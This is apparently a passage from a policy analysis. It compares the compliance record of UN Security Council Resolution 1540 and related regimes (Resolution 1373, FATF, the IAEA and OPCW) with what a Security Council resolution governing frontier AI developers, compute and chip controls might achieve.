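| Regulator | Does a law name one? | How many of its staff can test a frontier model themselves? |

The numbers could be misleading. A regulator that has delayed no releases may be dealing with careful developers, or it may not be checking them properly. Incident counts are even less reliable, because a country that reports many incidents may simply have more honest companies. Someone would need to ask follow-up questions, which the 1540 experts are poorly placed to do. A better precedent is the larger standing staff that the Council created in 2004 for the committee that monitors Resolution 1373. Those officials visit states, with their consent, to see how counter-terrorism laws operate.

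Most countries have no frontier developer and could fairly enter NA (not applicable) in several rows. A haven state could also do so until a developer moved in, so the Committee should add a rule that an NA lapses after a few months unless the government renews it. It should also keep some answers confidential, since a public list of unrepaired weaknesses would mainly help thieves.

None of this would work if a single member could hold up every question. Under the World Trade Organization's dispute rules, members adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it or a party appeals. An AI committee could similarly let routine questions and invited visits go ahead unless, say, nine members objected. Its chair could stay in office until the Council chose a new one. Governments that want tight control over the experts would dislike the voting rule, but the arrangement for the chair should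 be less controversial because it gives nobody new powers.

Recruiting experts would also be difficult, because people who can test a frontier model can earn far more at a company that builds one. The Committee could borrow staff from national testing institutes, but only a few countries have good institutes, and those countries tend to have developers to protect. A borrowed expert should at least not work on the matrix of the state that pays them.

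## What states have done since 2004

Almost every government has told the 1540 Committee something about its laws. Most missed the original deadline of October 2004, and only 129 had reported by April 2006. In 2011, 25 states had still not submitted a first report. By 2016 that number had fallen to 17, with 13 in Africa, three in the Asia-Pacific region and one in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to a background paper by the 1540 Committee (2016). The United Nations recorded that Mozambique's first report brought the total to 185 in 2022. The total had not changed by August 2025, when eight governments had still never reported.

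Many of the states that reported soon stopped. The *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), the outcome of that year's comprehensive review, counts 430 reports up to April 2016, 331 of them sent by the end of 2008. Sixty-three states, more than a third of those that had ever reported, had sent only one report, while 86 had sent more than two.

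The number of governments with an official point of contact for the resolution rose from 123 in 2020 to 157 in March 2026. Naming a contact takes very little work, but a voluntary action plan takes more because several ministries have to agree on what they will do. The Stimson Center counts 47 states that have submitted a plan.

### About half of the possible measures

The matrices show better what is in national law. In 2016 each matrix could record up to 332 measures under the resolution's second and third paragraphs. A law against possessing chemical weapons counts as one measure, for example, and a penalty for breaking it as another. The 1540 Committee found an average of 159 measures per state, or 48 per cent of the maximum. The average had been 93 in 2008 and 134 in 2011. Seventeen states had more than 300 measures in 2016, and 110 had 150 or fewer.

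The share varied a good deal by duty and by weapon:

| Duty (2016) | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit work on the weapons (paragraph 2) | 61% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
| Account for and secure materials (paragraph 3a and b) | 53% | 40% | 27% | 42% |
| Control borders and exports (paragraph 3c and d) | 44% | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| All duties | 51% | 50% | 42% | 48% |

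States have done best at prohibiting weapons by law, the least demanding of their duties under the resolution. A parliament can prohibit chemical weapons by adding a few lines to the criminal code, but accounting for toxic chemicals requires inspectors, records and an annual budget.

By the next review the figures had risen to 61 per cent for nuclear weapons, 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons. Feakes (2022), in *Open Consultations on the Comprehensive Review of Resolution 1540 (2004)*, quoted them from the background paper for that review. If the Committee counted in the same way both times, states were gaining about one and a half percentage points a year, much as they had between 2011 and 2016. At that rate they would need roughly another thirty years to cover everything. (Nobody really needs every state to fill every field, but the pace is slow by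 any standard.)

### Where the gaps are

Biological materials are the weakest area. In 2016 only 52 states had laws requiring anyone to account for the production of dangerous biological materials, compared with 104 for chemical materials and 179 for nuclear ones. Only 50 had laws on the physical protection of biological materials. The Committee called for "urgent action" on this. It also worried about chemical security, which had hardly improved in five years. In 138 states the Committee could find no law on the physical protection of chemical materials.

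Fewer states have adopted the more specific export control measures. For nuclear-related items, 178 states had some border control law in 2016, but 137 had an export control law, 114 required licences and 94 had a control list. A state can therefore count as having border controls without giving its customs officers a list of items to look for. Seventy-seven states had taken steps to check end users, and 60 had a catch-all clause like the one Malaysia later used for AI chips. At most 41 had any controls on the transport services that smugglers rely on.

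States appear to have done much better on finance. The Committee found measures against financing illicit trade in nuclear-related items in 33 states in 2011 and in 109 by 2016. But these were mostly general laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and a bank that screens customers against a list of terrorists will not necessarily notice a payment for centrifuge parts. Some governments told the Committee they needed practical guidance on how to apply these laws to proliferation.

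Regions differ more than weapons do.

| Region (UN grouping, 2016) | Prohibitions | Accounting and security | Borders and exports | All duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48% | 27% | 18% | 28% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 74% | 37% | 26% | 39% |
| Asia-Pacific | 61% | 33% | 36% | 41% |
| Eastern Europe | 89% | 68% | 82% | 80% |
| Western Europe and others | 89% | 72% | 90% | 85% |

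Some of this gap matters less than it seems. The Committee found that regions with less nuclear energy also had fewer measures to account for and secure nuclear materials. One regional group had about 500 civil nuclear facilities, while another had four. A country without a reactor can reasonably put off detailed rules about reactor fuel. It has less excuse to delay export and transit controls, since a smuggler can use a port in a country that makes nothing sensitive.

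### From a report to a stopped shipment

The Committee's figures cover reports quite well and laws fairly well, but they include almost nothing about enforcement or its results. A government can send a report without having passed a law, pass a law without enforcing it, or enforce it and still miss an important shipment.

In 2016, 179 states had legal measures to account for the production of nuclear materials, but only 108 had measures to enforce such rules. So in around 70 states, an operator who kept no records might face no penalty. The figures also don't show whether anyone in the other 108 states has ever checked the records.

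The counts of laws have problems too. Some measures that first appeared in the 2016 matrices came from laws that predated the previous matrices but had been left out of them. Other counts fell. The number of states with controls on brokering nuclear-related items dropped from 74 in 2011 to 65 in 2016, and the number with export control laws for biological materials dropped from 113 to 103. It seems unlikely that so many parliaments repealed their laws. The Committee attributes a similar fall in measures to secure biological materials to a stricter interpretation of the laws. If a stricter interpretation can lower a count by ten states, a modest rise may not show that states passed new laws. Large increases, such as the 46 additional states that prohibited private use of nuclear weapons, are harder to dismiss.

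The Institute for Science and International Security also ranks some 200 countries and territories on their strategic trade controls in its Peddling Peril Index. The index scores international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor trade, action against proliferation financing, and enforcement. The last two carry the most weight, so a country cannot do well by passing laws alone. The order is broadly similar to the Committee's, with rich Western countries near the top and poor or war-torn ones near the bottom.

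This agreement is only mildly reassuring. The index and the matrices both rely heavily on published information, so they can miss the same things. Enforcement is also hard to observe from outside, and a high score may partly reflect good governance in general. Because the index covers trade, it can do little to check the Committee's worst finding, which concerns the security of biological materials inside a country.

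### How much would have happened anyway?

The weapons treaties and the conventions against terrorism require some of the same laws as Resolution 1540. A state that prohibits the production of chemical weapons may be doing so to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and might have prohibited it even without the resolution.

States have generally done more to meet Resolution 1540's requirements where a treaty also imposed them, so the treaties seem to deserve much of the credit. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require states to prohibit transport of chemical weapons, and in 2016 only 106 states did, while 161 prohibited private manufacture. The main treaties and terrorism conventions do not cover delivery systems for nuclear weapons, and only 41 states had a law on the subject, one more than in 2011. The 179 states that required accounting for nuclear materials did so mostly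 because of their safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and only about 100 states had laws to secure those materials.

Other treaties explain only part of the increase in national prohibitions, however. The number of states that prohibited private transport of chemical weapons rose from 50 in 2011 to 106 in 2016, and the Chemical Weapons Convention can't account for that. The number that prohibited private manufacture of nuclear weapons rose from 115 to 146 over the same period, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause on criminal law. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism may explain part of the nuclear rise. But the terrorism conventions generally require proof of terrorist intent. Resolution 1540 does not, and this is probably the clearest thing it adds, at least on paper. A businessman who sold centrifuge parts purely for money could escape a law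 that copied the conventions, but not one that copied the resolution.

The Committee also points to Africa, where recorded measures rose by ten percentage points between 2011 and 2016, while the Committee was working closely with the African Union. This work is a plausible cause of the rise. But across all regions, states that started with few measures gained about 12 points on average, compared with about 4 for states that started with many, so Africa might have caught up somewhat without it.

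Successful prosecutions are also hard to credit to Resolution 1540. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had bought thousands of castor beans and made the poison ricin from them. A court convicted him in 2020. The resolution is meant to ensure that states can prosecute such cases, but Germany had outlawed the production of biological weapons long before 2004.

### Does the rarity of attacks prove anything?

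No terrorist had used a nuclear weapon before 2004, and successful attacks with nerve agents or germs were already rare. Supporters of the resolution can point out that no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon since then and that nobody has repeated Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent attack on a large city, but this is weak evidence that the resolution prevented attacks.

If such attacks would happen at random once every ten years on average without the resolution, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of a twenty-year period with no attack (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). If they would happen once every twenty years, the chance would be 37 per cent. Two decades without an attack are therefore weak evidence that anything prevented one, and weaker evidence that the resolution did. Intelligence work, military action against terrorist groups and the difficulty of making these weapons could also explain the absence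 of attacks.

Armed groups have still used chemical weapons since 2004. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2006 and 2007. Islamic State later made sulphur mustard, and international investigators found that it had used some against the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. The group held territory where neither Iraq nor Syria could enforce any law, so this wasn't really a failure of either country's criminal law. Resolution 1540 works through states and can do little where a state has lost control.

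A better test would be the number of attempts to buy sensitive items and the share that authorities stopped. But nobody knows how many attempts there are, so a rise in seizures could mean either better customs work or more smuggling.

### Why so many gaps remain

The usual explanation is lack of capacity. According to the Stimson Center, smaller administrations struggle to decide what to do first because treaties, UN resolutions and export control regimes make overlapping demands on them. The regional pattern fits this explanation, as does the fact that 59 states had asked for assistance through the Committee by 2016.

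States that asked for help didn't always get what they needed. The Committee counted 45 positive replies to the requests of the previous five years, a little over three for each, but most came from international organisations, and a reply might offer a workshop to a state that needed money for a customs laboratory. Kim Won-soo, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Council in December 2016 that the Committee had expanded its outreach while its capacity to respond to requests was declining, the United Nations reported. The review offered little remedy. Security Council Report's *Open Debate and Adoption of Resolution on the 1540 Comprehensive Review* (2016) describes its recommendations as fairly general, because every Council member had to accept them. A proposal to merge the experts and the UN's supporting staff into a new non-proliferation directorate got little support.

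Limited capacity can't be the only reason states have been slow to act, though. Malaysia told the Committee that it needed no help, yet took six years to pass its law. The number of states with measures against illicit trade finance roughly tripled in five years, while border and export controls as a whole rose by about five percentage points. Many governments were then trying to follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, partly because ignoring them can make it harder for a country to do business with foreign banks. Some of the increase in trade finance measures may come from how the experts counted. Still, it suggests that governments short of staff can pass laws quickly when they have a reason to. Many of them have no strong reason to worry about nuclear smuggling, and a small health ministry dealing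 with an epidemic has more urgent work for its staff than keeping a register of pathogens.

Political objections explain surprisingly little about whether states legislated. Pakistan and India were among the resolution's most outspoken critics in 2004, and both objected to the Council's authority. Yet Pakistan passed an export control act in September of that year, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. Both had other motives, since Pakistan had to repair its reputation after the Khan affair and India was seeking nuclear cooperation with the United States. Objections have done more damage inside the Committee, where members can use them to restrain the experts.

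These explanations are hard to tell apart in any one country, because a government that doesn't care about a duty will often say it lacks the means. Low priority probably explains more of the delay in middle-income trading countries, while lack of capacity probably explains more of it in the poorest countries.

Supporters view the same record more favorably. By 2016 three-quarters of the world's states had made it illegal for a private person to manufacture a nuclear weapon, and the average state had added 66 measures in eight years, even though the Committee cannot punish anyone. Feakes, who headed the small UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, told the 2022 consultations that the resolution had been a "helpful force" in reinforcing the convention. His unit had responded to every request for help that the Committee had passed on since 2021, though these came from only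 three countries, Botswana, Colombia and Sierra Leone. The supporters' case seems fair for the prohibitions but is much harder to make for the security of materials, which is what would prevent theft.

### What the pattern suggests for AI

Average implementation across 193 states would be a nearly useless measure for AI, because few states host a frontier developer and nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. If 185 states passed every law that an AI resolution required, but the United States and China were among the eight that didn't, implementation would be 96 per cent by country and close to zero by share of frontier training. A committee would need to publish both figures.

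Capacity should be less of a problem, since the governments that matter most can afford inspectors. The link between nuclear energy and nuclear controls is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that states tend to regulate an industry once they have one. But many governments want their AI developers to move faster, while none wants its reactor operators to lose uranium. The most likely obstacle is therefore that the few states that matter most will be reluctant to regulate, and training their officials won't change that.

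Biological materials are probably the closest parallel to model weights. A laboratory can grow more of a pathogen from a small sample, much as a thief can copy weights, and many private and university laboratories handle pathogens without inspection by any international agency. Twelve years after the resolution, states had in place only 27 per cent of the possible measures to account for and secure these materials. States could easily do as badly with a vague duty to protect model weights that had no treaty or agency behind it.

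Countries without AI developers would still matter as hosts for data centres and transit routes for chips. Chip controls would depend on customs systems in regions where states had in place 18 to 36 per cent of the border and export measures that Resolution 1540 calls for.

Giving all these countries the same long list of duties would make little sense. In 2016 the Committee suggested that it could consider what a state is able to make and export when it reviews that state's export controls. An AI resolution could adjust duties to each state's capacity from the start. For example, every state might have to name a contact, keep a register of large data centres and pass on reports of incidents, while the full duties would apply only where a developer trains models above the line. But states would need to have the law for those full duties in place before a developer arrived, because a company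 can build a data centre in much less than the six years Malaysia took to pass its act.

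## What happens when a state does not comply

A state that ignores Resolution 1540 breaches a binding Security Council decision but faces very few consequences. In September 2025, the 1540 Committee wrote again to the eight states that had never submitted a report and told them it was still ready to help (1540 Committee, *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair*, 2025).

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, does not provide for inspections or sanctions. The Council invites states to offer assistance in response to specific requests (paragraph 7) and calls for "dialogue and cooperation" (paragraph 9). The only hint of stronger measures is in paragraph 11, where the Council expresses its intention to monitor implementation closely and to take "further decisions" if necessary.

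Some governments feared at the time that a powerful state would treat Resolution 1540 as permission to act alone. Britain's ambassador assured them that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The Council could impose economic sanctions, which the Chatham House briefing by Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst gives as the obvious example, and could authorise force if sanctions proved inadequate. Paragraph 11 therefore gives the Council no new power. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state for failing to carry out the resolution. Its sanctions on North Korea and Iran concerned those governments' own weapons programmes.

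On the day of the vote, France told the UN Security Council that states should implement the resolution in a "cooperative spirit". It said the Committee's unanimity rule was states' best guarantee of dispassionate treatment. The rule also lets any Committee member block awkward questions to a friendly government.

### Matching requests with offers

A government that wants help fills in a form on the Committee's website, stating what it needs, which paragraph of the resolution the need falls under and what related help it has already had. It can ask for training, equipment such as detectors or licensing software, or a lawyer's help with a statute. The Committee then acts as a "clearing house" (UNICRI, 2024) and passes the request to states and organisations that have offered assistance.

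On paper, offers of help outnumber the listed requests. By November 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations had offered help, while the 1540 Committee's list in June 2025 held 33 requests for matching from 24 states. Fifty-nine states had asked by 2016, so many older requests have presumably dropped off the list. UNICRI counted 29 requests in June 2024, 14 of them from Africa. But the system is little used. The Committee received four new requests for matching in 2024 and none in the first seven months of 2025. When it asked every member state and 39 organisations to update their offers, two states and one organisation did so.

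The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) reports that states find it difficult to get technical help through the Committee, although it is the most obvious place to ask. The requests are part of the problem. According to the Stimson Center, the Committee has found that many governments can describe their needs only in general terms. A donor can do little with a general request for better border security, but a ministry that can name the equipment it lacks and the port where it would use it has already done much of the work it needs help with. Donors are dissatisfied too, and the Stimson Center built its own database of assistance programmes because no central list existed. Its *Assistance Support Initiative* summarises a 2021 paper that found that formal requests went unmatched even though hundreds of assistance activities were on offer.

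In November 2024 the Committee revised its procedure to speed up replies. Neither of the chair's two briefings in 2025 gives the number of requests that led to help. Some assistance bypasses the matching system. According to the United Nations, South Korea told the Council in August 2025 that it had helped pay for a workshop in Nigeria and a training course in Ethiopia.

Despite the poor matching of assistance, the case for cooperation is strong where a government lacks the means to comply. Trade sanctions on Sierra Leone, for example, would not train its customs officers, would hurt people who had never heard of the resolution, and might end the reporting that the Committee uses to find gaps. The Stimson Center sees promise in assistance that also serves development. For instance, a health ministry that tracks dangerous germs is better prepared for an epidemic.

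Assistance achieves much less when a government is able but unwilling to act, as Malaysia's long delay showed. An AI resolution that relied on assistance would therefore do little in the United States and China, but it could offer other countries something they want. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates attract members partly by supporting peaceful uses of the technology. Easier access to chips might be a similar incentive for AI.

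### Visits under Resolution 1373

The Council monitors Resolution 1373, on terrorism, more actively. Since 2005 the monitoring committee's staff have visited more than a hundred states, always with the government's consent. They often bring specialists from Interpol or the World Customs Organization. Over several days they question ministries, police and border officers, and then draft a report with recommendations. The committee's fifteen members approve the report and send it to the government, which usually decides whether anyone else may read it.

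A state that files a bad report gets follow-up questions and perhaps an offer of training, but no penalty. The Council could impose one only by making a new decision, as under Resolution 1540.

There is little good evidence on the effect of these visits. Governments that invite the visitors are probably more willing to begin with, and other bodies were pressing the same governments on terrorist financing at the time, so a new law after a visit is weak evidence that the visit caused it. The visits do produce better information than a matrix, because a visitor at a border post can see whether the officers check passports against a database, whatever the statute requires.

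The monitoring also did some harm, or at least failed to prevent it. Greenstock told the Council in January 2002 that monitoring human rights lay outside his committee's mandate. Governments learned from this that the committee would press them for tougher laws but would not ask how they used those laws. Human Rights Watch criticised this in 2004, and the staff later hired human rights specialists. An AI committee would do better to hire them at the start.

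### Lists that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets governments to do much more, although it cannot bind them. The G7 set it up in 1989. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its standards to some 200 countries and territories.

Officials from other governments assess the country by visiting it, studying its records and interviewing its banks. They grade its laws against 40 recommendations and also grade 11 practical results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the report. A country with poor marks normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF may agree an action plan with it and put it on a public "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and FATF asks all countries to take special measures against the countries on it.

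Grey-listing is not formally a sanction, but banks that consult the list may ask for more documents, charge more or stop dealing with the country altogether. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Matthew Collin and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2016 study of payment messages between banks. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, and the number they sent did not change.

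Countries on the list were also quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in the form FATF wanted, the political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019. FATF does not list countries at random, so some of them might have legislated anyway. But Pakistan's behaviour is hard to explain without the list. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and worked through 34 required actions to get off it. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. Nothing in the record of Resolution 1540 compares with Pakistan's response.

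Even so, FATF is better at getting countries to pass laws than at getting them to apply those laws effectively. Its own 2022 review found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that practice lagged well behind.

It has also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Banks often find it cheaper to drop a risky customer than to check one. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis used to send money home. Fear of American fines probably mattered as much in that case as FATF's standards. Until 2016 those standards described charities as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse, and some governments used this as an excuse to restrict them. In 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and civic groups.

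For AI, chip makers and cloud companies could play the role that banks play for FATF. A committee would publish a list of states that host large training runs without effective supervision, and suppliers would check customers there more closely or stop selling to them. Since 2024, FATF has given priority to its own members and to countries that are rich or have large financial sectors, and it allows the poorest countries more time. An AI list could similarly start with states that have large computing clusters.

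A list works only on countries that need access to the market. In 2000 FATF threatened to suspend Austria's membership over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. FATF gave the United States failing marks in 2016 for letting people hide who owned companies, but never put it on the grey list. The United States also designs most of the advanced AI chips, so a chip list would probably discipline Malaysia or the Gulf states quite well but have little effect on the United States, the most important state.

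### One weak state among 193

Pressure of this kind raises the chance that each state controls its developers, but with many states, even a small chance of failure in each makes it likely that at least one will fail. If each state is effective with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n states are effective is pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and 193 states, that is about one in 20,000, and on average nearly ten states would fail. If only five states had to be effective, the probability would be about 0.77.

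| Probability that each state is effective | 5 states | 20 states | 50 states | 193 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

For 193 states to do as well as five that are each effective with a probability of 0.95, each of the 193 would need a probability of almost 0.999. Even 0.95 looks optimistic, since the Stimson Center estimates that average implementation of Resolution 1540 was 56 per cent in 2022, and that is on the matrices' lenient count.

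States don't fail independently, although the illustration assumes they do. If they all copied the same faulty safety test, they would fail together. In the extreme case, where all states succeed or all fail, the chance of complete success would be 0.95 regardless of the number of states. Competition is a worse kind of dependence, because one lax state gives the others a reason to relax their own rules. The illustration also leaves out differences between states and the possibility that a government is only partly effective.

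The most important assumption is that one state's failure to comply defeats the whole system. This is fairly reasonable for a nerve agent, which a small group can make in a rented building. A frontier model currently needs an enormous cluster of chips, so a state with lax controls is harmless until a developer capable of training such a model does so there.

A slightly better model allows for this. Let five states host the frontier developers now, and let h be the probability that a developer manages to train a dangerous model in any other state that fails. The chance that controls hold everywhere is then:

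0.95⁵ × (1 − 0.05h)¹⁸⁸

If h is zero, the result is 0.77, as before. It falls to 0.70 if h is 1 per cent, to 0.30 if h is 10 per cent, and back to 0.00005 if h is 100 per cent. So keeping chips away from unsupervised developers may do as much good as persuading 188 more parliaments to pass a statute.

### Do only a few states matter?

Computing power is concentrated enough today that effective controls might plausibly be needed in only five states. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its data, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Researchers at Oxford found, also in 2025, that only about 32 countries hosted specialised AI data centres. If all 32 needed effective controls, and each had an independent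 0.95 probability of having them, the probability that all would have them is 0.19.

Thirty-two is the more worrying figure because a developer can move its training without moving its staff. A company can have its legal seat in one country, its researchers in a second and a rented cluster in a third. It can also move quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first large cluster, in Memphis, in 122 days. Cheap electricity and public money are already drawing clusters abroad. The planners of a campus announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025 want it to reach five gigawatts. Offering good terms does not in itself make the Emirates a haven state, but a haven state would offer much the same terms with less scrutiny.

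A firm that moves to a haven still needs chips that the United States can refuse to license, investors who may dislike the legal risk, and customers in the countries it has left. Many countries prosecute their own companies for bribing officials abroad, and an AI resolution could likewise require every state to apply its rules to training runs that its companies carry out or pay for elsewhere. The haven would then be left with firms that had cut their ties to every strict country, which would currently be expensive.

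Training a model of a given ability will take fewer chips over time. Training with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, takes about a month on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At eight months per halving, the same performance would take a sixty-fourth of the computation after four years. About 1,600 chips could then do the training in a month, and they could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Over the same four years, the computation needed would fall about elevenfold at the slow end of the range and nearly eight-hundredfold at the fast end.

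For any particular danger, the number of states whose compliance matters grows every year. The largest developers usually reach a new ability first, which gives governments and others time to prepare by repairing software or protecting power grids. That may be enough for cyberattacks, but it would help less if a model made it easy to design a pathogen, because protecting a population is harder than repairing software.

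### What inspectors could check

Any of these bodies would need to know where the chips are and who is using them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory through every sale, along with identity checks on buyers and proof of the chip's location after each sale. It also proposes limits built into the hardware that would automatically stop an unlicensed training run. Its contributors include the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, who has an incentive to present the tools as ready, but they concede that the hardware mechanisms in particular are not.

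The registry mostly needs law and paperwork. Chip makers' sales records could provide the first entries. Data centres could report how many chips they hold, how much electricity they use and which customers rent large blocks of capacity. At first, the registry would miss many of the millions of chips that companies and smugglers have already distributed. That gap would shrink as the old chips wore out or became outdated.

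The reporting threshold would have to be lower than some proposals suggest. *Toward a Global Regime* mentions one commonly cited figure, a cluster capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the capacity of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. A developer with a tenth of that capacity would need a month to pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and under ten months to pass California's. Regulators would have to count chips in much smaller clusters and add up what each customer rents in different places.

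Verifying a chip's location is also feasible. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The method can confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says, but it can't find one that has stopped responding.

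Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Training a dangerous model and serving customers with a harmless one both use a lot of power, so inspectors outside the building can't tell them apart. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers keep snapshots of a model during training, so that an inspector could repeat a short stretch and check whether the result matched. This method is still being researched, and it would expose valuable secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of concern over proprietary information. For now, inspectors could count chips, read logs and interview staff, which would catch a large undeclared cluster more reliably than a forbidden experiment inside a declared one.

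Resolution 1540 has none of these mechanisms, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have had for decades.

| | Resolution 1540 | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states hand over | Voluntary reports, mostly on their laws | Accounts of nuclear material | Declarations of chemicals and plants |
| Right of entry | None | Inspections under each state's safeguards agreement | Routine inspections, and "challenge" inspections at another member's request |
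| Who finds a breach | Nobody | A board of 35 states, by majority | Member states, by a two-thirds majority |
| What can follow | An offer of help | A report to the Security Council | Loss of rights under the treaty, or referral to the Council |

Inspectors miss violations too. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. But the agency could then inspect them, and in February 2006 its board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The 1540 Committee could not have inspected the sites or reported Iran in this way, and a single objecting member could have blocked such a decision. The biological convention, which has no inspectors, fared worse. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed the work. The chemical convention's strongest power is the challenge inspection,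 but no government requested one in the convention's first quarter-century.

Both inspectorates depend on the Security Council for serious penalties, which any permanent member can veto. The Council once avoided this problem, in its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal. A party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them. An AI resolution could use the same mechanism to cut off a haven state's supply of chips once a majority of an inspectorate's board had found a breach. However, when Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism against Iran in 2025, Russia and China denied that the returning sanctions had any legal force, and the dispute over the committee meant to supervise them has helped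 to keep the 1540 Committee without a chair.

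## Whether the Council would adopt such a resolution for AI

Any permanent member could veto an AI resolution. In 2004 none of the five wanted to block Resolution 1540, largely because of what its drafters had left out.

### The bargain of 2004

Resolution 1540 demanded very little of the permanent members. They are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and they kept their arsenals because the resolution's prohibitions concern non-State actors. Paragraph 5 confirmed this by ruling out any reading of the new obligations that would alter states' rights and duties under the three main weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. The paragraph could reassure states with and without nuclear weapons because it left the position of both groups unchanged. The nuclear powers kept their special status. The other states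 kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, along with the nuclear powers' promise, of doubtful value, to negotiate on disarmament.

The sponsors also targeted people whom no Council member wanted to protect. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, but none would argue in public that a private group should have nerve agents. Even Pakistan could accept the resolution, which did not oblige its president, Pervez Musharraf, to reopen the case of Khan, whom he had pardoned that February.

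China objected to a mention of interdiction in an early draft of the resolution. In 2003 the United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to stop and search ships and aircraft that they suspect of carrying weapons materials, and China did not want the Council to endorse such searches. The sponsors removed the reference, and paragraph 10 instead calls upon states to cooperate against trafficking in line with their own laws and international law.

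Other governments got the freedom to write their own laws and control lists, without which they would probably have resisted much more.

### Why AI companies are harder to bargain over

In 2004 governments could ban the weapons they feared, which were in private hands, and keep the state weapons they valued. With AI, the same companies build both the systems governments value and the ones people fear. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and that he meant to keep it that way (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The United States can't stay ahead without its private developers, and China needs its own to catch up. An exemption for licensed firms like the one in Resolution 1540 would therefore cover the developers most likely to build a dangerous model.

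The United States drafted Resolution 1540, but it would now have the most to lose from a similar resolution on AI. Another state would therefore have to sponsor the resolution and persuade the United States not to veto it.

Still, the American and Chinese governments share some fears. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI sharply lowers the technical and financial barriers to cyberattacks, and he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the new threats (*Tiền Phong*, "Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI"). American officials worry about similar attacks on their own networks. Neither government wants criminals to have a stolen model that can carry out such attacks. A resolution about theft and criminal misuse could therefore follow the 2004 bargain quite closely, but it would do little about a licensed developer that loses control of its own model.

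A rule that slowed American and Chinese developers equally would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, so in principle both governments could accept it. But each would need to believe that the other was complying, and nobody can yet verify what happens inside a data centre well enough to confirm compliance.

### What the Council has done so far

The Council has discussed AI often since 2023 but has not imposed any duty on states to control its developers.

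| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First formal meeting on AI, called by Britain | Discussion |
| December 2024 | Second meeting, called by the United States | Discussion |
| September 2025 | High-level debate, called by South Korea | Discussion |
| 31 December 2025 | Joint statement by Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece | The four undertake to keep following the subject |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts | Discussion |
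| 23 September 2026 | Briefing on frontier AI, called by France | Discussion |
| 19 October 2026 | Resolution 2832, on digital technology and children in armed conflict | Requests to states |
| 24 November 2026 | Debate on technology and conflict resolution, called by Latvia | Discussion |

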